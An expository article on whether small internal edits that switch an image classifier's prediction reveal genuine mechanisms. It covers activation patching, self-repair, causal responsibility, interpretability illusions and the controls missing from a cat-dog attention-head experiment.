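The experiments cover CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19, on everyday photographs and satellite images. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction, and erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it. "Countryside" had a negative strength on these images, so erasing it meant raising that strength to zero. For some images of deer, "forest" was enough to keep the class, which suggests that the network relied heavily on the background. A few short sets accounted for most of the images with a given prediction.

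To check that a set of concepts preserves the prediction, one should test every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They report evidence that this usually holds, though the original toy classifier does not meet the condition. Their erasure methods can also change the strength of concepts they are meant to leave alone, so an edit counted as erasing one concept may partly erase several.

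### How few pixels keep a class

Every image classifier takes pixels as input, so pixels could serve as a common unit. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for the smallest sets of pixels that preserve a classification in 15 networks from five families. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and a program called ReX, which hides different parts of an image and ranks the pixels by how much they contribute to the prediction. ReX then starts from a blank image and adds pixels in that order until the original class returns. The resulting set is only approximately minimal.

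| Family (three networks each) | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

The averages are for the 500 images with known labels. They differ clearly both between families and between networks in the same family. The two "Huge" vision transformers needed 15.6% and 10.3% of the image, while the smaller "Large" version needed 9.9%. The networks also relied on different pixels. The pixel sets for the best ConvNeXt and Inception networks had an overlap score of 0.163, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets. Misclassified images needed more pixels than correctly classified ones, by about 2.6% of the image.

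Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting. A network may also need few pixels because it is little affected by blank surroundings. ReX replaces the hidden pixels with a fixed value, so almost every image it tests is unlike a normal photograph, and a different filler might change the order of the families.

Like DD-CAM's sets, the sets ReX finds preserve a class rather than switch it. ReX sometimes finds several in one image, and an edit that hides pixels would have to disrupt all of them to stop the classifier from predicting that class.

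### Why the counts do not form a ranking

| Edit | Share of filters | Change in value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 filters, Chouman and colleagues | 3.6% | Activations × 30 to 70 | Chosen class in 76.3% of trials |
| 8 filters, Chouman and colleagues | 3.6% | Activations to zero | Any other class on about 38% of images |
| 20 filters, Ghorbani and Zou | 0.12% | Activations to average | Accuracy on all classes down from 74% to 8% |
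| 3 filters, Shah and colleagues | 0.013% | Weights to zero | Correct class on one image |

In all these cases, a small, carefully chosen group of filters had a large effect. Random groups of the same size had far less effect where the researchers tested them. Finding the right group often took much more work than editing it, as with COAR's 100,000 runs per image for ResNet-50. None of the researchers ruled out all smaller edits, so the counts are at best upper limits on the minimum.

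Which edit counts as smaller depends on whether we compare numbers of filters or percentages. Eight filters are fewer than twenty, but here they are about 30 times as large a share (3.6% versus 0.12%). The cell swaps of Goyal and colleagues can't be compared on either measure, because each swap edits all of a layer's filters at a single position.

The goals also differ. Switching an image to a chosen class is harder than switching it to whichever other class is easiest, and lowering average accuracy doesn't require switching a particular image or reaching a particular class. The starting margin matters just as much. Removing one filter may be enough when "cat" leads by 0.1, but a lead of 10 may require removing dozens.

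## Does a switch show that the component was necessary or sufficient?

In the toy classifier, removing A turns "cat" into "dog", so A is necessary for "cat" on that photograph. It doesn't follow that A is sufficient, since copying its activation into the run on a dog photograph might not produce "cat". Researchers test the two properties with patches in opposite directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising:

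- Noising starts with a run that gives the answer and overwrites a component with its activation from a run that doesn't. If the answer disappears, the original activation was necessary.
- Denoising starts with a run that doesn't give the answer and inserts the component's activation from a run that does. If the answer appears, the inserted activation was sufficient.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose components P and Q are both active on a cat photograph and inactive on a dog photograph, and both feed into a later unit. The "cat minus dog" difference is 1.5 when the later unit is on and −0.5 when it is off. The unit needs both P and Q in an AND arrangement, but only one of them in an OR arrangement.

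| Patch | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Cat run, P from the dog run | −0.5, dog | 1.5, cat |
| Cat run, P and Q from the dog run | −0.5, dog | −0.5, dog |
| Dog run, P from the cat run | −0.5, dog | 1.5, cat |
| Dog run, P and Q from the cat run | 1.5, cat | 1.5, cat |

If the classifier predicts "cat" only when P and Q are both active (AND), P is necessary for "cat" but not sufficient. The minimum edit is then one component to switch from "cat" to "dog" and two to switch back. If either component is enough for "cat" (OR), P is sufficient but not necessary, and the minimum edit is two components from "cat" to "dog" and one from "dog" to "cat". In the OR case, a researcher who noised one component at a time would miss both P and Q, because the other component would still produce "cat".

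Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement, in which the contributions add up. They show that both noising and denoising can find every member of an additive arrangement. Noising can also find every member of an AND arrangement but not of an OR, while the reverse is true of denoising. Most circuit-finding methods rely on noising, so they recover OR arrangements only partly, and the methods that estimate effects from gradients miss them altogether. In the language models Chen and colleagues studied, OR arrangements typically linked backup paths for the same function, while AND arrangements often linked paths with different functions that were all needed.

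Patching an activation from a dog run into a cat run tests necessity for one answer and sufficiency for the other. If the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog", the cat activation was necessary for "cat", and the dog activation was sufficient for "dog" with the rest of the cat run in place. This doesn't show whether patching the cat activation into the dog run would change the prediction to "cat". Joseph and Nanda describe a patch in one direction only, so that question remains open for the cat-dog head.

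Denoising can also make a late component seem responsible for work done by earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. In a run on random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its stored activation already reflects what the head did in the original run. Restoring the head alone does not. Similarly, copying the whole final CLS vector in a vision transformer always reproduces the source image's prediction, so it doesn't show where the network recognised the animal.

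### The starting margin

Whether a component counts as necessary also depends on how far ahead the original class was. Suppose six components contribute 3.0, 1.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to "cat minus dog", and the rest of the network contributes a fixed amount. If that amount is −6.1, cat leads by 0.2, or odds of about 1.2 to 1, and removing any one of the five largest contributions switches the prediction to "dog". If it is 1.7, cat leads by 8, or about 3,000 to 1, and removing all six still leaves the prediction as "cat".

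The six components do the same thing in both cases. So a switch from a starting difference of 0.2 is weak evidence that a component has a special role, and the lack of a switch from a starting difference of 8 is weak evidence that it has none. Photographs with both a cat and a dog may often have small starting differences.

This is why a researcher should report the change in logit difference beside the switch, and it also helps to divide that change by the starting lead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, does this for patches, so 1.0 means the patch removed the preference completely. For a classifier, a value above 1.0 means that the rival class has overtaken the original one. The component that contributes 3.0 has a ratio of 15 on the photograph with the small lead and 0.375 on the other. Because the ratio becomes very large when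 the lead is tiny, the raw change should appear too.

Some researchers call a component necessary without requiring that its removal change the model's answer. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examines a transformer that makes predictions from tables. It describes the contributions of two attention heads as both necessary and restorable, because the effects of ablating and patching them peak at the same layers. The largest effects of ablating these heads were about 0.015 standard deviations. "Necessary" here means that removing the head has a measurable effect, which is a much weaker claim than that removing it changes the model's answer.

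### Three ways to restore "vacuum cleaner"

Several equally small edits can switch the same prediction. In the sound-classification example by Cirillo and colleagues, patching any one of the first three MLPs was enough to change the prediction from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner".

If each MLP layer counts as one component, there are at least three minimum edits, each of size one. The network is a Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, so if the spectrograms are the usual size, each edit replaces about 151,000 individual numbers.

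Cirillo and colleagues conclude that the early layers are causally responsible for "vacuum cleaner". Their patches show that each of the three activations is sufficient to restore that answer in the rain run. They don't show whether any of them is necessary, because the reported patches are only in the restoring direction. They could test this by inserting the rain activations into the vacuum cleaner run, first one at a time and then all three together. If the model still answered "vacuum cleaner" after each single patch but not after the combined one, the MLPs would be backups for one another.

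The MLPs may also be successive stages of one process. Patching the first changes the input to the second and third, so all three edits could work by passing the same information along. To check this, a researcher could patch the first MLP while holding the next two at their rain values. If the prediction no longer switched, the first MLP had acted through at least one of the other two. Path patching, which lets an edit affect only a chosen later component, can then trace the individual connections.

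### Causes that single edits miss

Philosophers have long known that removing one possible cause at a time can give the wrong answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies this to neural networks, using a standard example of overdetermination in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either throw alone would have shattered the bottle, so removing one at a time suggests that neither caused it. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed.

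Overdetermination could arise in a network if two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, so that removing either one changes very little. The backup pair E and F in the earlier toy example behaves like this. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them still has a measurable effect.

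But this reassurance applies to the logit difference, not the predicted class. In the example where cat leads by 8, each of the six components affects the logit difference, but none switches the class alone. The boundary between two classes is a threshold, and Mueller warns that researchers create the same problem when they measure continuous effects and then keep only the components above some threshold.

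Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by disabling active components and strongly activating inactive ones. This would find both members of an OR pair without testing every combination. Using only single ablations keeps the search manageable but can miss components. He argues that some kinds of information may be stored more redundantly than others, and such a search would miss those kinds systematically.

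A component can also matter to a later component without affecting the answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. In a network, an early head might strengthen the evidence for "cat" while also triggering a later component that cancels the increase. Removing the head would then leave the logits almost unchanged.

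To find such components, he measured effects on a feature inside a small language model instead of on the model's answer. Earlier researchers had traced how the model continues a numbered list, and their circuit included this feature, which is in the fourth layer and seemed to have no inputs. He found a chain leading to it, starting with features that respond to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. A similar search could measure effects on the cat-dog head's activation to find what the head relies on.

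### When later components compensate

Self-repair is a form of preemption in which later parts of a network make up for an ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models that take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the task. The compensation is incomplete, making up for about 70% of the lost effect in one study they cite.

With 70% compensation, removing A from the toy classifier would lower the difference by 0.6 instead of 2.0, and the prediction would still be "cat".

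*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing the drop in the head's direct contribution to the logit with the drop in the logit itself. If the direct contribution drops by 2.0 and the logit by only 0.6, self-repair accounts for the other 1.4. In the language model Pythia-1B, many heads in later layers showed imperfect self-repair, including heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. The final normalisation step probably explains the self-repair in the last layer. Removing a large contribution can shrink the total vector, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

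Compensation can also come from an opposing component that weakens, without a spare part switching on. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines a task in which the language model GPT-2 Small must produce a name from earlier in the sentence. Three heads copy the name into the answer, and two later heads lower its score. When the copying heads are disabled, the later heads lower the score less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. In the toy classifier, suppose C's contribution is always −0.55 times A's. C still adds −1.1 on the original photograph, but removing A now also brings C's contribution to zero. The difference falls to 0.6, and the prediction remains "cat".

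These measurements all come from language models. The nearest evidence for a vision transformer is Huang and Chang's finding that patching the CLS token in the middle layers left the predicted count unchanged. They tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new information into the token. If so, the later layers overwrote the edit with what they would have written anyway. This differs slightly from self-repair, in which later components behave differently because of the ablation.

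The method used for Pythia-1B should also work for a vision transformer, since the final CLS vector is a sum of separate contributions. If Joseph's head is in the last layer, self-repair is limited because only the last MLP and the normalisation step could compensate.

### Responsibility and the size of the vote

Redundant causes can receive partial credit. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

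responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to change sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Those who voted for the loser have a responsibility of 0.

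The same voting arithmetic applies to logits. Suppose each of eleven components adds either +1 or −1 to "cat minus dog", and patching in a dog activation changes +1 to −1. If six components add +1 and five add −1, the difference is 1, and patching any one of the six switches the class. If all eleven add +1, the difference is 11, and the minimum edit is six components. A single patch lowers the difference by 2 in both cases, so the responsibility of each +1 component falls from 1 to 1/6 only because the margin is larger.

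When editing more components can never undo a switch, a component's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest switching edit that would fail without it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) defines responsibility in much the same way, as 1 divided by the size of a minimal necessary set. In the classifier with D, E and F, removing E and F together switches the class, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. D contributes 0.6 to the logit difference but has a responsibility of 0, because removing it never changes the class, whatever we do to E and F. Responsibility for a class is therefore a poor guide to how much a component contributes to the score.

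The answer also depends on which changes we allow. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who control 8 and 3 votes and both support the winner. The larger voter has a responsibility of 1. The smaller voter has a responsibility of 1/2, because the 3 votes become decisive if the larger voter splits the 8 votes evenly. If splitting were impossible, the 3 votes could never decide the result. Setting a head to zero is like moving all 8 votes at once, while moving its activation partway towards zero is like splitting them.

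A more serious difficulty is that activations can take many values. If any new value were allowed, then even component C, which is evidence for "dog", would have full responsibility for "cat", because making it stronger evidence for "dog" would switch the prediction. Chockler and Halpern discuss restricting the definition to allowable settings. For a network, the obvious restriction is to allow only a replacement value stated in advance.

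The theory is more helpful when a component has a backup. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's revised definition from 2015, which lets a researcher hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually had. For a head with a dormant backup, this suggests disabling the head while holding the backup at its original activation. If the prediction then switches, the head was a cause even though an ordinary ablation didn't reveal it. This combination of activations may not occur for any photograph, so the earlier cautions about unnatural activations still apply.

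*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) calls a cause a but-for cause if it passes the test without holding anything else fixed. The definition also requires that no smaller part of the cause would pass. A subset-minimal switching edit fits this description. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) applies the concept of responsibility to image classifiers, but to the input image rather than the network's internal components.

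### Having information, using it and passing it on

A component can pass tests of necessity and sufficiency while its role remains unclear. Huang and Chang compared an image containing shapes A and B with one containing only A, in the same place. They copied the middle-layer activation at A's position between the two runs. Copying it from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed the count from 2 to 1. Shape A looks the same in both images, so the activation must have contained information about the rest of the image. However, probes could recover the total from such activations only poorly.

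With more shapes, the patches did not reliably change the count to the source image's value. In one test, the source image had a rectangle and two squares, and the recipient had only the squares. Copying the activations at both squares changed the prediction from 2 to 3, the source image's count. In another test, the source image had a rectangle and three squares, and the recipient had only the rectangle. In some middle layers, copying the activation at the rectangle's position changed the prediction from 1 to 2, which is the wrong count for both images. Also copying one square's activation raised the prediction to 3, but copying the activations of the rectangle and any two squares never produced 4. The patched activation was sufficient to change the prediction, but not to reproduce the source image's count.

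Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four properties of attention heads that researchers often run together:

- Necessity: disabling the head damages performance on a task.
- Decodability: a simple probe can identify the task from the head's activation.
- Ablation reversal: putting the head's own activation back repairs the damage on the same prompt.
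- Cross-prompt transfer: inserting the activation into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation the source prompt asked for.

In one experiment, the language model Qwen added and subtracted clock times. Disabling the five selected attention heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from disabling it. This head seemed a good candidate for carrying the information about which operation to perform.

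Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Copying the activation from a prompt that also asked for subtraction raised that log-probability even more, by 1.338, so the patch had carried over general features of the prompt and not the instruction to add.

Eight heads or groups of heads repaired the damage in this way, but none passed the transfer test, so the first three properties don't guarantee the fourth. This doesn't rule out that some attention heads carry a transferable computation. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, all in language models of similar size. The method did find transferable information in some control experiments, but those did not closely match the conditions of the failed transfers.

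A small starting margin makes a switch easier but does not guarantee one. In another of Quirke's experiments, editing part of one head's activation raised the log-probability of the source answer by 0.222 but did not change the top answer, even on prompts chosen because the answers were nearly tied.

### What an ablation leaves open

Even when a component is clearly necessary, the ablation does not show what it computes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, explain this by comparing the network with a much simpler causal model, which needs only three variables to describe an ablation: the input, the output and an on-off variable for whether the component is disabled. This model has no variable for what the component represents, such as "cat" or "pointed ears". Geiger and colleagues conclude that an ablation can test whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

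Activation patching can test a more specific hypothesis, because the simple model can include a variable with several possible values. Suppose one researcher thinks component A registers cats, and another thinks it registers pointed ears. Setting A to zero switches the class to "dog" under either hypothesis. Patching A from suitable source images can separate them, provided that A is the only component whose activation changes and that its two possible values fall on opposite sides of the switching point:

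| Source image for A | If A registers cats | If A registers pointed ears |
|---|---|---|
| Another tabby | cat | cat |
| Spaniel, with drooping ears | dog | dog |
| Husky, with pointed ears | dog | cat |
| Scottish Fold, a cat with folded ears | cat | dog |

A switch after patching from the spaniel supports both hypotheses equally. Only the husky and the Scottish Fold can tell them apart.

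## Can a small edit switch the class by a route the model does not normally use?

The hypotheses about cats and pointed ears both assume that component A affects the class on ordinary photographs the same way it does in the experiment. A search for a small switching edit gives no reason to believe this, because it tries many edits and keeps whichever moves the logits furthest, even if that edit works through a part of the network that plays no role in normal classification.

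### Adversarial images

The plainest example is an edit to the image itself. An adversarial image is a picture with faint noise added, computed to make a classifier mislabel it. In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu show a photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled "sombrero" with 90.69% confidence. After they added noise too faint to notice, the network labelled it "magnetic compass" with 100.00% confidence.

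Such small changes can have this effect because there are so many of them. Suppose "cat minus dog" were a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224-pixel image, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. If we move each value by 0.01 in the direction that favours "dog", the difference falls by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, which is enough to remove the toy classifier's lead for "cat". If we choose the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the difference typically moves by about 0.004.

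The noise that makes GoogLeNet label a sombrero as a compass does not explain how the model normally recognises compasses. Similarly, a small internal edit found by searching for one that switches the class may work by a route the model does not normally use.

Rathi and Yu used activation patching to find out where the noise has its effect. They made adversarial copies of 256 ImageNet photographs, each aimed at a random wrong class. They ran each copy through the model, replacing one filter's map at a time with its map from the original photograph. The most effective filter for each image restored about a fifth of the lost logit difference on average, but across the 256 images there were 184 different most effective filters. There were still 54 when all the copies came from one photograph and only the target class varied. Nearly all the filters were in the later layers. Joseph's head is in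 a late layer too, so its position is not evidence that the edit used a normal route.

### A direction that has no effect by itself

Researchers often want to edit less than a whole component, since one activation vector may carry several kinds of information along different directions. They can replace only the part of the vector that lies along a chosen direction v, which has length 1:

patched = recipient + (source · v − recipient · v) × v

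The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this kind of patch can change the output even when the component as a whole plays no part in the decision.

Suppose a component produces two numbers, (−1, 0) on a cat photograph and (1, 0) on a dog photograph. The first number distinguishes the two animals, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second number, by subtracting it from "cat minus dog", but it is zero on every ordinary photograph. The rest of the network contributes 0.5 on the cat photograph. If we now copy various parts of the activation from the dog run, we get the following:

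| Part copied from the dog run | Patched activation | Cat minus dog | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | cat |
| First number | (1, 0) | 0.5 | cat |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0.5 | cat |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0.5 | cat |
| Part along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | dog |

Along the diagonal, the source has a value of 1/√2 and the recipient has −1/√2, so they differ by √2. Multiplying the diagonal direction by √2 gives (1, 1), and adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch has turned a difference in the unused first number into a change in the second number, which matters. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction causally disconnected and the second number's direction dormant.

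An automatic search would find this diagonal. If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the second number is 2 × cos θ × sin θ = sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the intended effect. In one MLP layer, patching along the direction they found removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. Without the direction's disconnected part, patching removed only 13.5%, and patching the entire layer slightly increased the logit difference. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the logit difference, and 127.5% without the part that the most relevant later heads ignore.

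MLP layers have many directions in which this problem could arise. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 intermediate numbers and compresses them into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the intermediate numbers have no effect on the layer's output. The MLP layers of a Base-size vision transformer have the same dimensions.

### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as facts about how networks arrange information, and think a good method should find them.

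Wu and colleagues argue, in part, that the test for an illusion can reject a good explanation. They take a three-unit network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit obviously carries the signal. They split its direction into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Copying the third unit from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives an output of 5. Copying along only the part that can affect the output gives 1.8, so the third unit would count as an illusion under the test.

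This result depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse, but this calculation contradicts them. Their doubts about the test are still partly justified, because it cannot distinguish the third unit from the supposedly illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, which also gives 5 after the same treatment.

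The deeper disagreement is over which descriptions of a network are valid. The same layer can be described as doing nothing or as making two contributions that always cancel, and a patch along one direction separates those contributions. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the coordinates of their toy network makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one. For GPT-2, they consider cancelling contributions unlikely. Their best evidence is that they could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, which cannot contain anything learned about names.

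Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half the logit difference is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only reproduce the source prompt's answer. The same objection applies to searching for a minimum edit on one photograph with one source image.

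### Why whole heads and filters are safer

Joseph copied a head's whole vector. In the two-number example, copying both numbers had no effect because the dormant number is also zero in the dog run. A whole-vector patch inserts a value that the component produces on some image, so it cannot separate directions that normally change together inside that component.

Copying a component's output from another run can still separate components that normally cancel. Suppose head P contributes +1 to "cat minus dog" on cats and −1 on dogs, while head Q contributes −1 on cats and +1 on dogs. Their sum is always zero, so together they never affect the class. But copying P alone from a dog run into a cat run lowers the difference by 2, and a search over single heads would report P as a promising result. Wu and colleagues make the general point that ordinary patches can produce the same situations as patches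 along a direction. Whether P belongs to a "normal route" is partly a matter of definition, because P carries information about the animal and later layers use it, but Q cancels its effect in unedited runs.

### Pathways made of inactive neurons

A search for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a prediction can also go wrong by including many neurons that were inactive on the image, as Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. Some researchers had treated such a set as the image's critical pathway, meaning the part of the network that carries the decisive information.

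Some neurons suppress others, so an edit can activate a neuron that was inactive on the original image. Suppose neuron R outputs 1 minus the activation of neuron S, or zero if the result is negative. On a cat photograph, S has an activation of 2, so R is inactive. If the search sets S to zero, R rises to 1. If R supports "cat", it can then make up for evidence that the search removed elsewhere. R then appears in the final set even though it contributed nothing to the original prediction.

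To show how far this can go, Khakzar and colleagues designed a search that favours inactive neurons while trying to keep the network's response the same. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of which had been inactive on the original image. The objective therefore allows a selection made up mostly of inactive neurons, but this is not the usual result. The share was about 8% for distillation guided routing, a published method, with its standard starting values.

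The researchers recommend choosing neurons by their contribution to the response instead. One of their measures multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly the output responds to a slight change in it. An inactive neuron always scores zero on this measure, so the absence of inactive neurons from these pathways is not evidence that the method works. A more informative test used a photograph of figs. The researchers kept only 2% of the neurons and generated an image that maximised the response of the remaining network. The image showed the figs when they chose neurons by contribution, but looked like noise for most of the pathways found by pruning.

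Khakzar and colleagues assume that an inactive neuron contributes nothing, which is open to question. If a dog filter had been active on the cat photograph, the network might have predicted "dog", so the filter's zero is arguably part of the reason for "cat". Their result still suggests that any switching edit can be checked easily by listing the neurons that become active after the edit but are inactive on both the source and the recipient image. Many such neurons would suggest that the edit switches the class by a route the model does not normally use.

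### Controls for a switching edit

The obvious control is to make random edits of equal size. For a head, this means measuring the distance between its old and new activations, then adding random vectors of that length to the old activation. If many of these edits also switch the class, the prediction was fragile and the original edit was not unusual. The random edits have to be at the same position as the original, because most positions in a transformer's last layer cannot affect the answer. Chouman and colleagues use the same logic when they compare selected filters with random ones. Passing this control shows that the particular edit matters, but not that it works by a route the model normally uses. Adversarial noise passes easily, since it moved the logit difference by 1.5 in the earlier calculation, while random noise moved it by 0.004.

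The reverse patch copies the cat activation into the dog run. If this raises the "cat" logit relative to "dog", the original edit probably did more than damage the network, because damage is unlikely to push the logits in opposite directions in the two runs. The diagonal patch from the two-number example also passes this control. In reverse, it turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), which raises "cat minus dog" by 1. A researcher would have to patch the whole activation, or remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the patch, to detect the problem with the diagonal patch.

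An edit may move the prediction to the intended class or merely away from the original one. Patching from a single source image often can't distinguish the two, but patching from several classes helps. If patching a tabby image from a collie, a husky and a banana gives "Border collie", "husky" and "banana" respectively, the patched activation carries information about which class to predict. If all three give "Border collie", the edit only removes evidence for the tabby, and the model predicts the runner-up class.

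The other logits help rule out general disruption. A specific edit should change the logits for "tabby cat" and "Border collie" much more than those for "banana" or "fire engine". The researcher can also insert the same activation into runs on unrelated images, such as photographs of fruit or vehicles. If those predictions change too, the activation disrupts the network regardless of the image.

### Making the edit gradually

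A switch compares only two points, the old activation and the new one. A graded edit fills in the steps between them:

activation = (1 − t) × old + t × new, with t rising from 0 to 1

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, apply this idea to images by using an image-editing model to change one property gradually and recording the classifier's output at each step. They trained one network on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When they gradually darkened the fur of a light dog, the predictions of both biased networks changed to match the fur colour. The ordinary network still predicted "dog", although its score for "cat" rose. Darkening the background had little effect on any of the networks.

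Their score for a property is the average size of the change in output per step, ignoring its direction. On this dog, the fur-colour scores were nearly the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, yet only the biased networks switched. The gap was wider over all the test photographs of dark cats, where the biased networks scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the ordinary one scored 0.0015. They check that the changes are systematic by shuffling the order of the steps 10,000 times and comparing the scores. Even a background score of 0.00006 passed this test, so passing it is little evidence of how much a property matters.

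Comparing only the first and last images in a series can miss effects that appear in between. Penzel and Denzler photographed toy animals on a turntable and measured how well CLIP matched each picture to the correct name. The match was best from the side and worst from the front or back. Comparing only the pictures before and after a full turn would have shown no effect, because they are the same.

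For an internal edit, the steps show whether the switch holds over a range of values or depends on one particular value. They are less useful for deciding whether the route is normal. With the diagonal patch, "cat minus dog" falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.5, with no sign of an abnormal route. In the small network by Grant and colleagues, the misleading edit does nothing until t reaches two thirds, when the normally inactive third unit switches on. But the natural change from the first cat to the first dog also does nothing until two thirds, when the first unit switches on. A sudden jump is a reason to check which units became active, but it does not by itself show that the edit used an abnormal route.

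A researcher could combine graded patching with gradual image editing. If an image editor turns the tabby into a collie step by step, the head's activation at each step shows the path it takes on nearly natural pictures. A graded patch that stays close to that path is more believable than one that leaves it. Penzel and Denzler warn that image editors sometimes change the wrong thing, so someone has to inspect the edited pictures.

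### What is missing for the cat-dog head

Joseph and Nanda report few of these controls in their post:

| Control | How to apply it to head 4 | Reported in the post? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-vector patch | Copy the head's entire output at the CLS token | Yes |
| Intended class | Patch from collie, husky and banana photographs | In part: the class became "Border collie", but the source image is unknown |
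| Random edits of equal size | Add random vectors of the same length at the CLS token | No |
| Reverse patch | Copy the tabby activation into the source run | No |
| Third classes | Compare all 1,000 logits before and after | No |
| Unrelated images | Insert the same vector on pictures without cats or dogs | No |
| Graded edit | Move from the old vector to the new one in ten steps | No |

Joseph replaced the whole vector, so the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues is unlikely to explain the switch. This reasoning would no longer hold if someone searched for the most effective single direction within the head and edited only that. Replacing the whole vector also does not rule out a second head that normally cancels this one's effect.

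The missing controls would take only a little over 200 runs in total, with 100 random vectors and 100 unrelated photographs. Comparing the third classes needs no extra runs because the program has already computed their logits. The random vectors are the natural place to start because they would show whether the two classes were nearly tied.

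## Does the result hold beyond one image, and when does it amount to a circuit?

Even if Joseph's edit passed every control for an abnormal route, it would support only a claim about one photograph. To claim that head 4 generally distinguishes cats from dogs, a researcher has to apply the same edit to other pictures.

### Testing the same edit on new images

The researcher has to choose the component before looking at the new images. Suppose none of the 144 heads in a Base-size transformer has a special role, but each has a 1% chance of switching the prediction on a particular fragile photograph. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one head switches it is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76%. Anyone who tries every head will therefore usually find a "decider", but that head will have only a 1% chance of switching the prediction on the next fragile photograph.

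The replacement rule has to stay fixed too. A single source photograph cannot match the background of every new image, so one option is to erase the cat from each new photograph with image-editing software and copy the head's output from the result. The researcher can then apply the edit to several groups of pictures in which the two classes are close. Three explanations of the original switch predict different results:

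| New photographs | Head 4 detects tabbies | Head 4 separates cats from dogs | The edit disrupts the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tabbies with collies | Often switch | Often switch | Often switch |
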